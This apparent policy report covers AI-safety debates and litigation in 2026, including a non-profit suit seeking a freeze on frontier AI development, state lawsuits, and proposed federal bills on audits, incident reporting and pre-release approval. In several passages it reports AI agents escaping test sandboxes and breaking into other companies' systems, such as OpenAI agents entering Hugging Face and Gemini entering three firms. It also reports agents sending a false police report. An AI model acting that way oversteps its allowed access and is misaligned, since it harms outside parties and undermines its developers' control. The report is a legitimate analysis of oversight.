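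The statement asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed" to pace automated AI development. It did not call for a pause. The reasoning is that a company or country that slows down alone will fall behind, so everyone needs a way to check that the others are slowing down too. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the signatories' comments show they disagree with one another. They agreed more easily on the need for a way to slow development than on when to use it.

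The heads of the leading laboratories had stayed away from the 2023 pause letter, but OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the new one, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Sam Altman said that the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, and that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September, after more incidents had come to light, Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown, which Altman and Elon Musk endorsed, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, disagreed and told CBS News that "we should go as fast as we can", according to Radio Generation's *Gemini AI breaches three companies during Google security trial*.

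The AI safety group Encode helped to organise the employees' letter and had also signed Public Citizen's. The two requests are compatible, but Congress could require audits using existing technology, while the tools to verify an international slowdown still have to be invented.

### The companies' request for public money

On 27 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies published an open letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. They warned that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread within months and could hit hospitals and water treatment plants. The Irish Times (2026) reported that they called on AI laboratories to give defenders access to their best models, and on governments to coordinate and help fund cyber defence.

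Branch called this hypocrisy "staggering and disgusting" in Public Citizen's *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter*. He argued that a threat serious enough for urgent government action was also serious enough for binding rules on the companies that created it. Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* also reports his complaint that the plan would further enrich Silicon Valley without protecting the public from AI development.

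The companies have a financial interest in the proposal, because governments that pay for "capable defensive AI" will buy much of it from the signatories. Hospitals would still need the help, because attackers can already use open models from other countries, and no American rule on developers would change that. A small water utility also cannot pay for good security by itself. Public funding for defence and binding rules for developers deal with different parts of the problem, and Congress could adopt both.

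The charge of hypocrisy is fair to only some of the signatories. Google belongs to trade groups that had fought the state safety laws, but Anthropic had supported all three, and OpenAI had come to support two. Branch was also wrong to say the summer's break-ins happened because companies had "deployed" agents without adequate safeguards. The companies were testing those agents, with safeguards deliberately turned off.

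### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned in a series of posts on X. He wrote that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns*, 2026). He predicted "superhuman systems that can hack anything" (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*, 2026). He cited the summer's incidents as a warning.

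Other researchers had resigned with public warnings before Coxon. *AI Researchers Resign From Anthropic and OpenAI Citing Safety Concerns* reports that Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, and Zoë Hitzig of OpenAI both resigned in February. Coxon's departure drew far more attention, and Axios counted more than 115 million views of his announcement. He told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. Because he gave up his shares, the old suspicion that such warnings are marketing hardly applies to him. His sincerity is very believable, but most of what he said was a forecast, and colleagues with the same knowledge chose to stay.

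Branch responded in Public Citizen's *Concerns over AI Corporations’ Safety Failures Reach Fever Pitch* that voluntary slowdowns were not enough. He claimed that the only protections in the United States were "completely voluntary", which overlooks California's law. His claim that no agency was capable of investigating serious AI incidents was better supported. The outside reviews of the summer's break-ins were done at the companies' invitation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and in OpenAI's case also by Redwood Research. Anthropic was generous in giving METR wide access to its records and staff for an initial eight weeks, but a company with more to hide could have chosen not to invite any reviewers.

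Branch also accused the companies of having "covered up" incidents. This is unfair to OpenAI and Anthropic, which published long and fairly self-critical reports. Google's conduct gives the charge more support. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular told the affected laboratories about the problem in late July. Google informed the three companies whose systems Gemini had entered, but told the public only on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal had asked about it. Willison (2026) quotes Google's explanation that the break-ins did not warrant disclosure because the model had caused no harm and had stopped each time. No federal AI law required Google to let anyone else check this judgement about its own model.

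## November 2026: four non-profits ask a court to freeze frontier AI development

On 12 November 2026, nine days after the midterm elections, four non-profits asked a court in San Francisco to stop the five leading frontier developers from building AI systems more capable than the ones they already had. Public Citizen, the best known of the four, had been asking presidents and Congress for new rules since 2023. It now argued that the companies were already breaking California law, so a judge could act without new rules.

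### The parties and the two orders

Public Citizen's partners are the child safety group Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI. Phil Aroneanu, a co-founder of the climate campaign 350.org, founded the Irreplaceable Education Fund, and Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, runs the Alliance for Secure AI. The groups' lawyer is Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey. *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms* (Redmond, 2026) reports that his new law firm sued OpenAI in March on behalf of a 49-year-old woman who blamed ChatGPT for severe psychiatric problems.

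The defendants are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) describes two requests. The non-profits ask the court to bar each company from developing or deploying a system more capable than its own best system on the day of filing. They also ask it to bar the companies from letting AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable systems.

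The second order adds almost nothing to the first, since a company barred from developing a better model is also barred from having an AI develop one. It is more useful as a fallback, because a judge who thought a complete freeze too drastic might still accept a limit on recursive self-improvement.

Neither order would take ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude off the market. Aroneanu wants the freeze to last until the technology is "under control" and Americans "have a say and a stake in its future", according to the plaintiffs' press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted. The first condition resembles the one in the 2025 superintelligence statement, and a judge would have just as much trouble telling when the companies had met it.

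### The argument from unfair competition

Section 17200 of California's Business and Professions Code prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. A business that breaks almost any other law usually breaks this one too. A private plaintiff can then ask for an injunction, often even when only officials can enforce the other law. Private plaintiffs cannot win damages under the section, but the four non-profits want a halt to frontier AI development, not money.

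The complaint calls five practices unlawful, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026): recursive self-improvement, developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, deploying systems that hack other people's computers, and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control. No California statute mentions the first two as offences, so the plaintiffs rely on public policies they find in state law. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) lists three: promoting the safe development of frontier AI, preventing businesses from creating a public nuisance, and protecting computers from unauthorised access.

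SB 53, California's frontier AI law, is a poor basis for a freeze, though it is the obvious source for a policy of safe development. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and follow them, and is written on the assumption that they will keep building models. The legislature had passed a duty to withhold unreasonably risky models in an earlier bill, SB 1047, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. The companies can also cite *Cel-Tech*, a 1999 case in which the California Supreme Court held that plaintiffs may not use section 17200 against conduct the legislature has clearly permitted. However, *Cel-Tech* may not be enough to defeat the claim, because failing to forbid something is not the same as clearly permitting it.

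The plaintiffs' facts are strongest on their claim of unauthorized computer access. OpenAI has admitted that its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and the complaint also alleges that AI agents entered databases without permission and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. But California's computer crime statute punishes people who *knowingly* gain access without permission, and OpenAI didn't know that its agents had left their test environment.

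The plaintiffs try to close this gap with a California law that took effect in January 2026. The law bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI therefore could not avoid responsibility by arguing that the agents chose their own methods. But the law still allows other defences, including that the company could not have foreseen the harm, and it does not remove the need to prove knowledge for crimes that require it. It also refers to harm to the plaintiff, and Hugging Face is not a plaintiff in this case.

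The remedy also does not fit these incidents. Most of the summer's break-ins happened in badly sealed tests, and an order to seal them properly would address that directly. A freeze would let the companies keep running the same tests on the same models. The plaintiffs can reply that a more capable model would do more damage the next time a barrier failed. They are probably right, but their argument would then be about future risk rather than past intrusions.

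The plaintiffs must first show that they have standing to sue. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under section 17200 have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. In 2023 the California Supreme Court allowed a doctors' association to sue the insurer Aetna because the association's staff had spent time helping doctors deal with one of Aetna's policies. The policy threatened the association's existing mission, and the staff had not spent that time preparing the lawsuit.

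All four plaintiffs say that AI development forced them to divert resources from planned work, Boston 25 News reports. Public Citizen, which also works on drug prices and campaign finance, should find this easier to show than the Alliance for Secure AI, whose planned work was already about AI risk. The 2023 ruling helps explain why the groups chose a state court, since federal judges have become much less willing to accept diverted resources as an injury.

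Platkin summarized the case by saying that it is "patently illegal" to develop and release products that a company knows are "unsafe in any respect". This misstates the law, since companies legally sell chainsaws and chemotherapy drugs, which are unsafe in some respects. The complaint's claim that no other industry has the right to regulate itself is also exaggerated, since carmakers certify that their own cars meet government standards.

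### Harm that has not happened

A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with something the community shares, such as its health or safety. Polluted water and blocked roads are typical examples. California courts have applied the idea to dangerous products too. In 2017 an appeals court held three companies responsible for lead paint in old houses because they, or firms they had taken over, had promoted it for indoor use while knowing it was poisonous. That precedent helps the plaintiffs show knowledge, since AI executives have talked about their products' dangers for years, but it helps less with showing harm, because lead paint had already poisoned children.

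A court can act before damage occurs. Judges have long treated a large store of gunpowder beside houses as a nuisance even if it has not exploded, and section 17200 expressly covers anyone who "proposes to engage" in unfair competition. But when the danger is disputed, unlike that of gunpowder, judges generally want strong evidence that the harm is likely and reasonably imminent.

*The AI x-risk lawsuit waiting to happen*, an essay on existential risk ("x-risk") by a writer who disclaims any legal training, explains why such a suit would be difficult. American courts prefer to stop people from repeating conduct that has already killed somebody, so much depends on whether a court sees frontier AI as a new case of something familiar, such as shoddy work on a bridge. The writer thought a suit could succeed if courts widely accepted the facts about AI risk, but several better-informed people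 were pessimistic. Many practising lawyers seem pessimistic too, judging by Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*, which reported in September that they advised caution about suing before a disaster.

The plaintiffs respond that the defendants themselves have supplied the evidence. The complaint quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", Elon Musk's warning about the destruction of civilisation, and Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world".

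California's rules of evidence let a plaintiff use a party's own words against it, so a judge would probably admit much of this, but how much it would prove is uncertain. Altman made the remark before OpenAI existed and may well have been joking. Amodei did not derive the 25 percent figure from data, and it covers the whole future of AI, not Anthropic's next model. It is also an admission by Anthropic only, so the plaintiffs will need different evidence against Meta, none of whose leaders signed the 2023 extinction statement. Athrappully reports that in August Mark Zuckerberg called it "inherently problematic" to think AI so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power is safe.

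Common Dreams reports that the complaint also quotes David Robinson, a former OpenAI employee who worked on safety and warned in October of risks "much larger" than the meltdown of a nuclear power station. Because he no longer speaks for the company, the plaintiffs would probably have to call him as a witness, and OpenAI's lawyers could then question him about the basis for his warning.

Anthropic submitted a filing to the Securities and Exchange Commission on 10 November, two days before the suit. According to the complaint, Anthropic wrote in it that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Companies word such filings carefully because investors can sue over misleading ones, but the risk of a lawsuit also leads them to list every danger they can think of. The filing is therefore good evidence that Anthropic considers a catastrophe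 possible, but very weak evidence of how likely it is.

The judge needs to know how much the injunction would reduce the risk, so even a trustworthy figure for the total risk would not settle the case. Suppose the chance of disaster is 25 percent, and freezing these five companies would lower it only to 20 percent because developers elsewhere would carry on. That five-point reduction would be a huge benefit if the disaster were human extinction, but the actual reduction might be much smaller, or a freeze might let a less careful developer take the lead. None of the executives' statements includes an estimate of the reduction, and it is hard to see which expert could provide one.

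Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, makes the related criticism that the 63-page complaint tends to treat a company's incomplete understanding of its models as an inability to control them. Nobody can completely predict the behaviour of a drug or a financial market either, and regulators allow both because they can monitor and limit the risks. Hetzscholdt finds the evidence of safety failures substantial but the case for this injunction much harder to make. That assessment seems right, though the comparison with drugs also helps the plaintiffs, because drugs need a regulator's approval before sale.

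### What counts as "more capable"

A company that breaks an injunction is in contempt of court, so the order must make clear what it forbids. "More capable" is clear enough for comparing two models released several years apart, but it is hard to apply to successive updates, because a new model may be better at chemistry and slightly worse at programming. An existing model may also solve harder problems once the company gives it a search tool or more time to work.

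If a gain on any task counted, the order would forbid nearly every improvement, including those that help defenders find security flaws. If only the average counted, a company could make a model much better at designing viruses and offset the gain by making it worse at French. The judge could avoid both problems by naming the abilities that matter, such as hacking, biology and autonomous research, and appointing an expert to test for them. A cap on training computation would be easier to enforce but would miss improvements that companies make after training.

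The baseline is also a problem because a company's best system on 12 November might have been a prototype that nobody outside the company had used, and the company would have a strong incentive to describe it as extremely capable. The order would preserve the five defendants' ranking on that day. Those with weaker models could never catch up with the leader, which is an odd result for a law on unfair competition. Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers, which are not defendants, could overtake all five.

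### A political question?

OpenAI has already argued once that courts should leave such decisions to others. In 2025 Tamlyn Hunt, a scholar at the University of California, Santa Barbara, who lives in Hawaii, asked a federal court there to stop the company from deploying ChatGPT and its other products in the state. Hunt had spent two years trying to get Hawaii's legislature to set up an office of AI safety, but the bills had died early. The suit claimed defective products, failure to warn, negligent design and public nuisance. Hunt describes it in Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*.

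Hunt asked for a pause until OpenAI did what it had previously said was necessary, including devoting 20 percent of its computing resources to safety research. This request was more manageable than the one in San Francisco because it concerned one company and one state, and a judge could check OpenAI's records to see how much computing power went to safety research. Its obvious weakness was that a voluntary promise does not usually become a legal duty when a company abandons it.

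OpenAI first asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that regulating AI is a "political question" for Congress and the president. Under this doctrine, federal courts decline cases that the Constitution assigns to another branch, or for which no legal standard exists. Hunt replied that neither Congress nor the president had done anything, which is more a complaint about politics than an answer to the doctrine. The defence still looks weak, because courts routinely decide claims about defective products, and a product's importance doesn't make those claims political.

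Climate litigation is the closest comparison. Several states sued power companies for contributing to global warming, calling it a public nuisance. An appeals court rejected the companies' political question defence, but the Supreme Court ruled for the companies in 2011 because Congress had already authorised the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate those emissions. No agency has comparable authority over frontier AI, so the AI companies could not easily win on the same ground.

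A California doctrine poses a greater risk to the San Francisco plaintiffs. The state's judges may refuse an injunction under section 17200 if granting it would involve them in complicated economic policy, and appeals courts have approved such refusals in health care disputes. A freeze on five of the world's most valuable technology businesses would surely qualify as economic policy. It would also affect national security and investors' savings. A judge hears only from the parties and whoever files a brief, whereas legislators can hold hearings, create an agency, pay for its experts and change rules that turn out badly.

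The courts have some advantages. A judge can compel companies to hand over internal documents and executives to testify under oath, and the companies may not lobby a judge in private. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen says the suit only asks the court "to apply existing law". That would fairly describe an order against further break-ins, but it is much less accurate for a general freeze, which would go further than any frontier AI bill California's legislature has passed.

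Companies have responded to earlier lawsuits by arguing that the complaints relied too heavily on general warnings. A 2023 class action accused OpenAI of stealing personal data and disregarding a "catastrophic risk to humanity", Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices* reported. Like the November suit, it asked for a temporary freeze. In a similar case, OpenAI answered that the 117-page complaint had 230 footnotes, mostly citing other people's commentary on AI, and lacked basic facts about any violation of privacy, according to Legal Newsline. Microsoft complained of "doomsday hyperbole" and said the plaintiffs had identified no harm to themselves, PC Gamer's *Microsoft says AI data privacy lawsuit 'devotes 198 pages to doomsday hyperbole'* reported. The November plaintiffs can cite break-ins that the companies have documented in their own reports.

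Other plaintiffs accuse the companies of going too slowly. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a September antitrust suit claiming that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development, at the expense of paying subscribers. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that on 16 November a federal judge in California refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from a class action by AI users over the companies' collaboration. An injunction would remove much of this legal risk, because a company that stops on a judge's orders is not conspiring with its competitors. Executives who say they would slow down if everyone did might privately oppose a freeze less strongly than their lawyers will in court.

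### The requests by Florida and eight other states

State attorneys general asked courts to limit model development before the non-profits did, but only at OpenAI. The states' cases began with harm to children and other users, as the table's second column indicates.

| Plaintiff | Main legal claim | Limit sought on AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Tamlyn Hunt, Hawaii, 2025 | Defective product, negligence, public nuisance | No deployment in Hawaii until OpenAI keeps its earlier safety promises |
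| Florida, 2026 | OpenAI misled users about ChatGPT's safety | No new models without outside oversight |
| Eight other states, October 2026 | OpenAI misled users, and ChatGPT coached some to harm themselves or others | No self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values |
| Four non-profits, November 2026 | Unfair competition, based partly on public nuisance | Nothing more capable than each company's best; no autonomous AI research into better models |

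Florida sued in June and added its request on new models in September, after the summer's break-ins. The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Outside oversight is the most practical of the four limits because it would let development continue and give the judge someone to consult on technical questions. Florida would still have to specify who the overseers would be and on what grounds they would refuse a model.

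The eight states' condition could be stricter in practice than a freeze, though it sounds milder. Nobody knows how to *ensure* that a model shares human values, or which humans' values a court should choose, so OpenAI might never satisfy it. The states, like Florida, also have to connect the remedy to the wrong. If a company lied about the safety of a chatbot, a judge can readily order it to stop lying and fix the chatbot. Banning research into self-improving models addresses a different danger from the one the teenagers in these cases faced.

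The attorneys general have two advantages over the non-profits. They can enforce their consumer protection laws without showing that they lost money, and voters elected most of them, so it is harder to accuse them of usurping a political decision. But each of the eight sued in their own state's courts (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). OpenAI can't train one model for Iowa and another for Kansas, so a single strict order could bind its research everywhere, and two orders might conflict. The companies complained in Congress about this kind of patchwork, and their complaint is stronger here than it was against the three similar state laws on frontier safety.

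In response to Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had more safeguards. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". The non-profits' suit names five companies, which partly addresses that objection.

### The first responses and the next steps

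Meta declined to comment on the November suit, and the other defendants did not immediately reply to reporters. As of 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no judge had ruled. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that on 30 November the leaders of the two companies separately called for tighter rules and cited their companies' recent voluntary pauses. Their lawyers may also cite those pauses as evidence that an injunction is unnecessary. The plaintiffs can answer that a company may end a voluntary pause at any time, and that judges are generally suspicious of defendants who stop a practice only when they are being sued.

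The companies will probably begin with a demurrer, a request to dismiss the case even if everything in the complaint is true. The judge would then decide only whether these plaintiffs may sue and whether California law could support what they ask for, and would not have to decide how dangerous AI is. If even part of the suit survives, the plaintiffs can demand internal risk assessments and question executives under oath. The public might learn more from that evidence than from any of the companies' voluntary reports.

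Athrappully says the plaintiffs want an immediate injunction. To get one before trial, they would have to persuade the judge that they are likely to win and that waiting would hurt them more than a freeze would hurt the companies. California also requires private plaintiffs who win a preliminary injunction to post security for the other side's losses in case the order proves wrong. The five frontier developers could lose far more in even a few months than the four non-profits could pay.

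## December 2026: what the groups demand and what the companies accept

Four non-profits want a San Francisco judge to order a freeze that goes further than anything the frontier developers have accepted. The two sides are much closer on milder measures than they were in 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic now want Congress to require published safety plans, incident reports and outside audits, as many of the groups do. The companies still disagree, with the groups and with each other, about whether the government should be able to stop a release and whether anyone should limit the research that leads to the next model.

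### Seven measures

The table shows five companies' positions in early December 2026, inferred from their responses to state laws and federal proposals and from the voluntary agreements they had signed. "None stated" means a company had taken no clear position in any of these. Google and Microsoft have made their own proposals, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes as less detailed than Anthropic's.

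| Measure | Wanted by, for example | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plans | Encode | For, by law | For, by law | Its trade groups resisted state laws | Its trade groups resisted state laws | None stated |
| Incident reporting | Public Citizen | For, once a model is deployed | For, by law | Its trade groups resisted state laws | Its trade groups resisted state laws | Voluntary alerts |
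| Third-party audits | Public Citizen | For, every year | For, with evaluators inside companies | Voluntary | Voluntary | Open to outside assessment |
| Pre-release approval | Humans First | Compulsory test, but no veto | For | None stated | Zuckerberg objected even to voluntary review | None stated |
| Liability | Signatories of the Pro-Human AI Declaration | For, in cases of severe harm | For, after a catastrophe (2024) | Against, for users' misuse (2025) | None stated | None stated |
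| Limits on recursive self-improvement | Future of Life Institute | Measure it first | For, a speed limit | None stated | None stated | None stated |
| General pause | Irreplaceable | Slower pace, no halt | Slower pace, no halt | DeepMind's chair backs a slower pace | None stated | None stated |

Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said in September that the large developers and the safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside audits, and he thought Congress could act on these measures quickly, Saxena reported. This is only loosely true of Google and Meta. Their chief executives signed the White House accord, which includes external auditors, but the accord has no penalties, so it is much easier to accept than a law.

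The groups disagree about how much audits can do. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants every frontier developer audited, told AP that as models become more powerful "it's harder to conduct oversight of them" (AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026)). Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who used to work on responsible AI at Meta, thinks outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". An auditor may find that a test environment leaks, but someone else needs the power to make the company fix it. In a paper she co-wrote in September, Bogen also warned that audit rules could protect established companies from competitors, and that the industry's proposals mostly target catastrophes and may miss harms to civil rights, according to Broadband Breakfast's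 *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

Lau and colleagues report that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants to combine compulsory incident reports, liability rules, and government authority to halt models that threaten a catastrophe. Its support helps the other groups because critics can't easily dismiss the Project as hostile to business.

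### OpenAI's federal blueprint

OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law in early June 2026. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, examines what it would take to make each provision work.

Under the blueprint, a federal law would replace the California, New York and Illinois laws and apply the duties they share nationwide. Developers would test their models for severe risks, publish their methods, report serious incidents and hire an auditor every year. The Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would evaluate the most capable models before release. In March 2025 OpenAI asked for a "purely voluntary" partnership and protection from liability. It has since written that the world needs "more than voluntary commitments" and opposed "blanket safe harbors"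 from liability for severe harm.

Developers would have to let CAISI test their models, but they would not have to follow its advice. If the centre found that a new model gave real help with a pathogen and recommended stronger filters, the developer could still release the model unchanged, as long as it published the finding and its response. Khan thinks publicity and the threat of liability would be enough for most risks, but not for a catastrophe, which no later payment can undo.

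A developer could also release its model without penalty if CAISI missed a deadline. If five companies each finished a model every two months, the centre would have to do 30 evaluations a year. Its budget is now $10 million, although the June draft in Congress would have given it $300 million over three years. Khan points out that the rule would bind companies least when the centre was busiest. She suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission.

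OpenAI's position is also reasonable, because an agency with no deadline could block a model by never finishing the test. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic, ten days after the blueprint, made that worry more credible. The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November, comes close to Khan's compromise. The National Security Agency would have 30 days to review a model, with the option of 30 more. A developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the developer could go ahead if the government still had not finished by then. Gottheimer wants the government to do the reviews because outside testers lack the necessary security clearances.

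The blueprint also depends on measurements that nobody knows how to make. OpenAI calls recursive self-improvement potentially the most consequential safety issue of the coming decade, and wants CAISI to develop ways to measure it with the companies' help. A company can count how much of its code AI writes, but that would not show whether research was speeding up or whether people still understood it. Khan warns that whoever designs the measure will in practice decide what counts as dangerous. The companies have to contribute because they have most of the expertise, but she wants the public body to write the final measure and have outsiders validate it.

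Incident reporting has a similar problem. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, and four years later the government still had no settled definition of an incident. In June, OpenAI's proposal covered incidents "involving deployed models". In July, the company's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, a breach it might not have had to report under its own proposal. Khan also notes that a developer cannot observe incidents once it has published a model's weights for others to run.

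Khan is more sceptical than OpenAI about private auditors, because few people are qualified and the companies under audit would be paying them. With only about five frontier developers, government staff could do the checking, which might be quicker than creating a new profession. Khan also wants companies to file unredacted reports confidentially with a regulator, because otherwise they could hide almost anything by calling it a trade secret.

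Her concern about timing applies to every proposal that replaces state law. Congress can displace a state law as soon as it passes a bill, but CAISI would need years to build its tests. Unless Congress kept state laws in force until the tests were ready, companies could spend those years subject to neither.

### Anthropic's two versions

Eight days after OpenAI, Anthropic proposed a system based on aviation safety, in which the government could block a model that failed its tests or withdraw one already in use. This put Anthropic much closer to Humans First than to OpenAI on approval before release, though Anthropic and Humans First had little else in common.

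In October, however, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might even make a dangerous model legally harder to stop. Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates were "viscerally angry" and that Anthropic promised a revision.

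On 30 November Dario Amodei published a stricter outline. Companies would assess risks before training a model or using it internally. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with "employee-like access", and the government could block models it judged unsafe. He also suggested that companies should have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

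The wait would give people time to find a model's faults before they carried over to the next one. It would also matter more as research got faster. If AI cut the time needed to develop a new generation to two weeks, a company could produce 26 generations a year. A 90-day wait after each would reduce that to three or four. But the rule would not limit how much each generation could improve, and a company might try to evade it by calling a new model an update.

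Critics told Common Dreams that the outline would still fail to stop the most dangerous advances. More fundamentally, it is unclear which version Anthropic would defend in a negotiation. A draft that a company gives lawmakers privately is usually better evidence of its position than an essay by its chief executive, but Amodei's essay came later, and the groups can at least hold him to it.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

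The FRONTIER Act began as the safety part of the June discussion draft. The table compares the draft with the July bill. It draws on Broadband Breakfast's account of the draft, the Future of Privacy Forum's analysis of its definitions, and the bill's text from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
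| Outside checks | Licensed auditors every six months | An audit every year; licensed reviewers for the largest developers |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |
| Catastrophic risk | Harm need not come from one incident | Harm must come from one incident |
| Model deceives its developer | Not a reportable incident in itself | Reportable if it materially raises catastrophic risk |

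Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also face licensed reviews, which are more demanding than the audits, so halving the number of audits is less of a concession to them than it looks. A reviewer could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the company had ignored its advice. This would give reviewers a reason to be strict even with large companies.

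The standard they would apply is unusual. A model passes if its benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. For example, a model worth $300 billion to the economy with a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster costing $10 trillion would pass, because the expected loss is $100 billion. No regulator would accept a 1 percent chance of such a disaster from a chemical plant, however profitable the plant was. Nobody can estimate a model's benefits or its risk well, so a reviewer could justify almost any answer.

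The bill requires companies to report a loss of control even if nobody is hurt or it happens during a test, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in at Hugging Face. But the bill does not define "loss of control". It also lets officials raise the computing and spending thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to build dangerous models below those thresholds, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

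The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's development of AI if it created an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026)). OpenAI supports the Act, which suggests that it accepts this emergency power even though it rejected a veto over ordinary releases.

Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, which promotes independent verification, praised the bill for creating a market of verifiers who would be "accountable for real-world outcomes", according to Capitol Releases. Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the Foundation for American Innovation, called the bill unusually promising. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI had praised even the June draft for its attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, though not for its limits on state law, ArcaMax reported. Five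 months later, his group was asking a court for a freeze. The two positions are compatible, but the summer's break-ins had made milder measures seem less adequate to some of the groups.

Trahan's November revision would widen incident reporting and require disclosures and audits about recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had hoped for a floor vote on the AI package in December, but he had not signed on to the revision. It is also unclear whether OpenAI's support extends to it.

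### The MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts

The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require government approval before any release of an advanced model. Independent organisations would do much of the testing. The act directly contradicts OpenAI's blueprint, but Anthropic's June proposal and Amodei's November outline both accept the act's central idea. A public statute should also appeal to the groups that object to the administration's secret rules.

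The SAFE AI Act goes further. It would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. They would presumably have examined the prototype behind the July break-in. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous. If courts read the act's liability provision as strict liability, Hugging Face could have sought compensation from OpenAI without having to show carelessness.

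The act would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve, or how fast the company increases the resources used to develop them. A limit on resources is much easier to enforce, because inspectors can count chips and measure electricity use but have no agreed way to measure general capability. CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight" of research, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let the agency ban fully automated AI research. They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three main bills.

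The act's Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah, describes it more modestly, saying companies should "show they've done their homework" before a model goes into wide use. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also quotes Jacobs, a Democrat, as saying that "no industry gets to police itself". Amodei's outline shares much with the act, including evaluators inside companies. But most of the act's measures would start only 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in June 2027, they would begin in December 2028, perhaps several generations of models later. The emergency power to halt a model would start almost at once, and might be the only part of the act that mattered until the other measures began.

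### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

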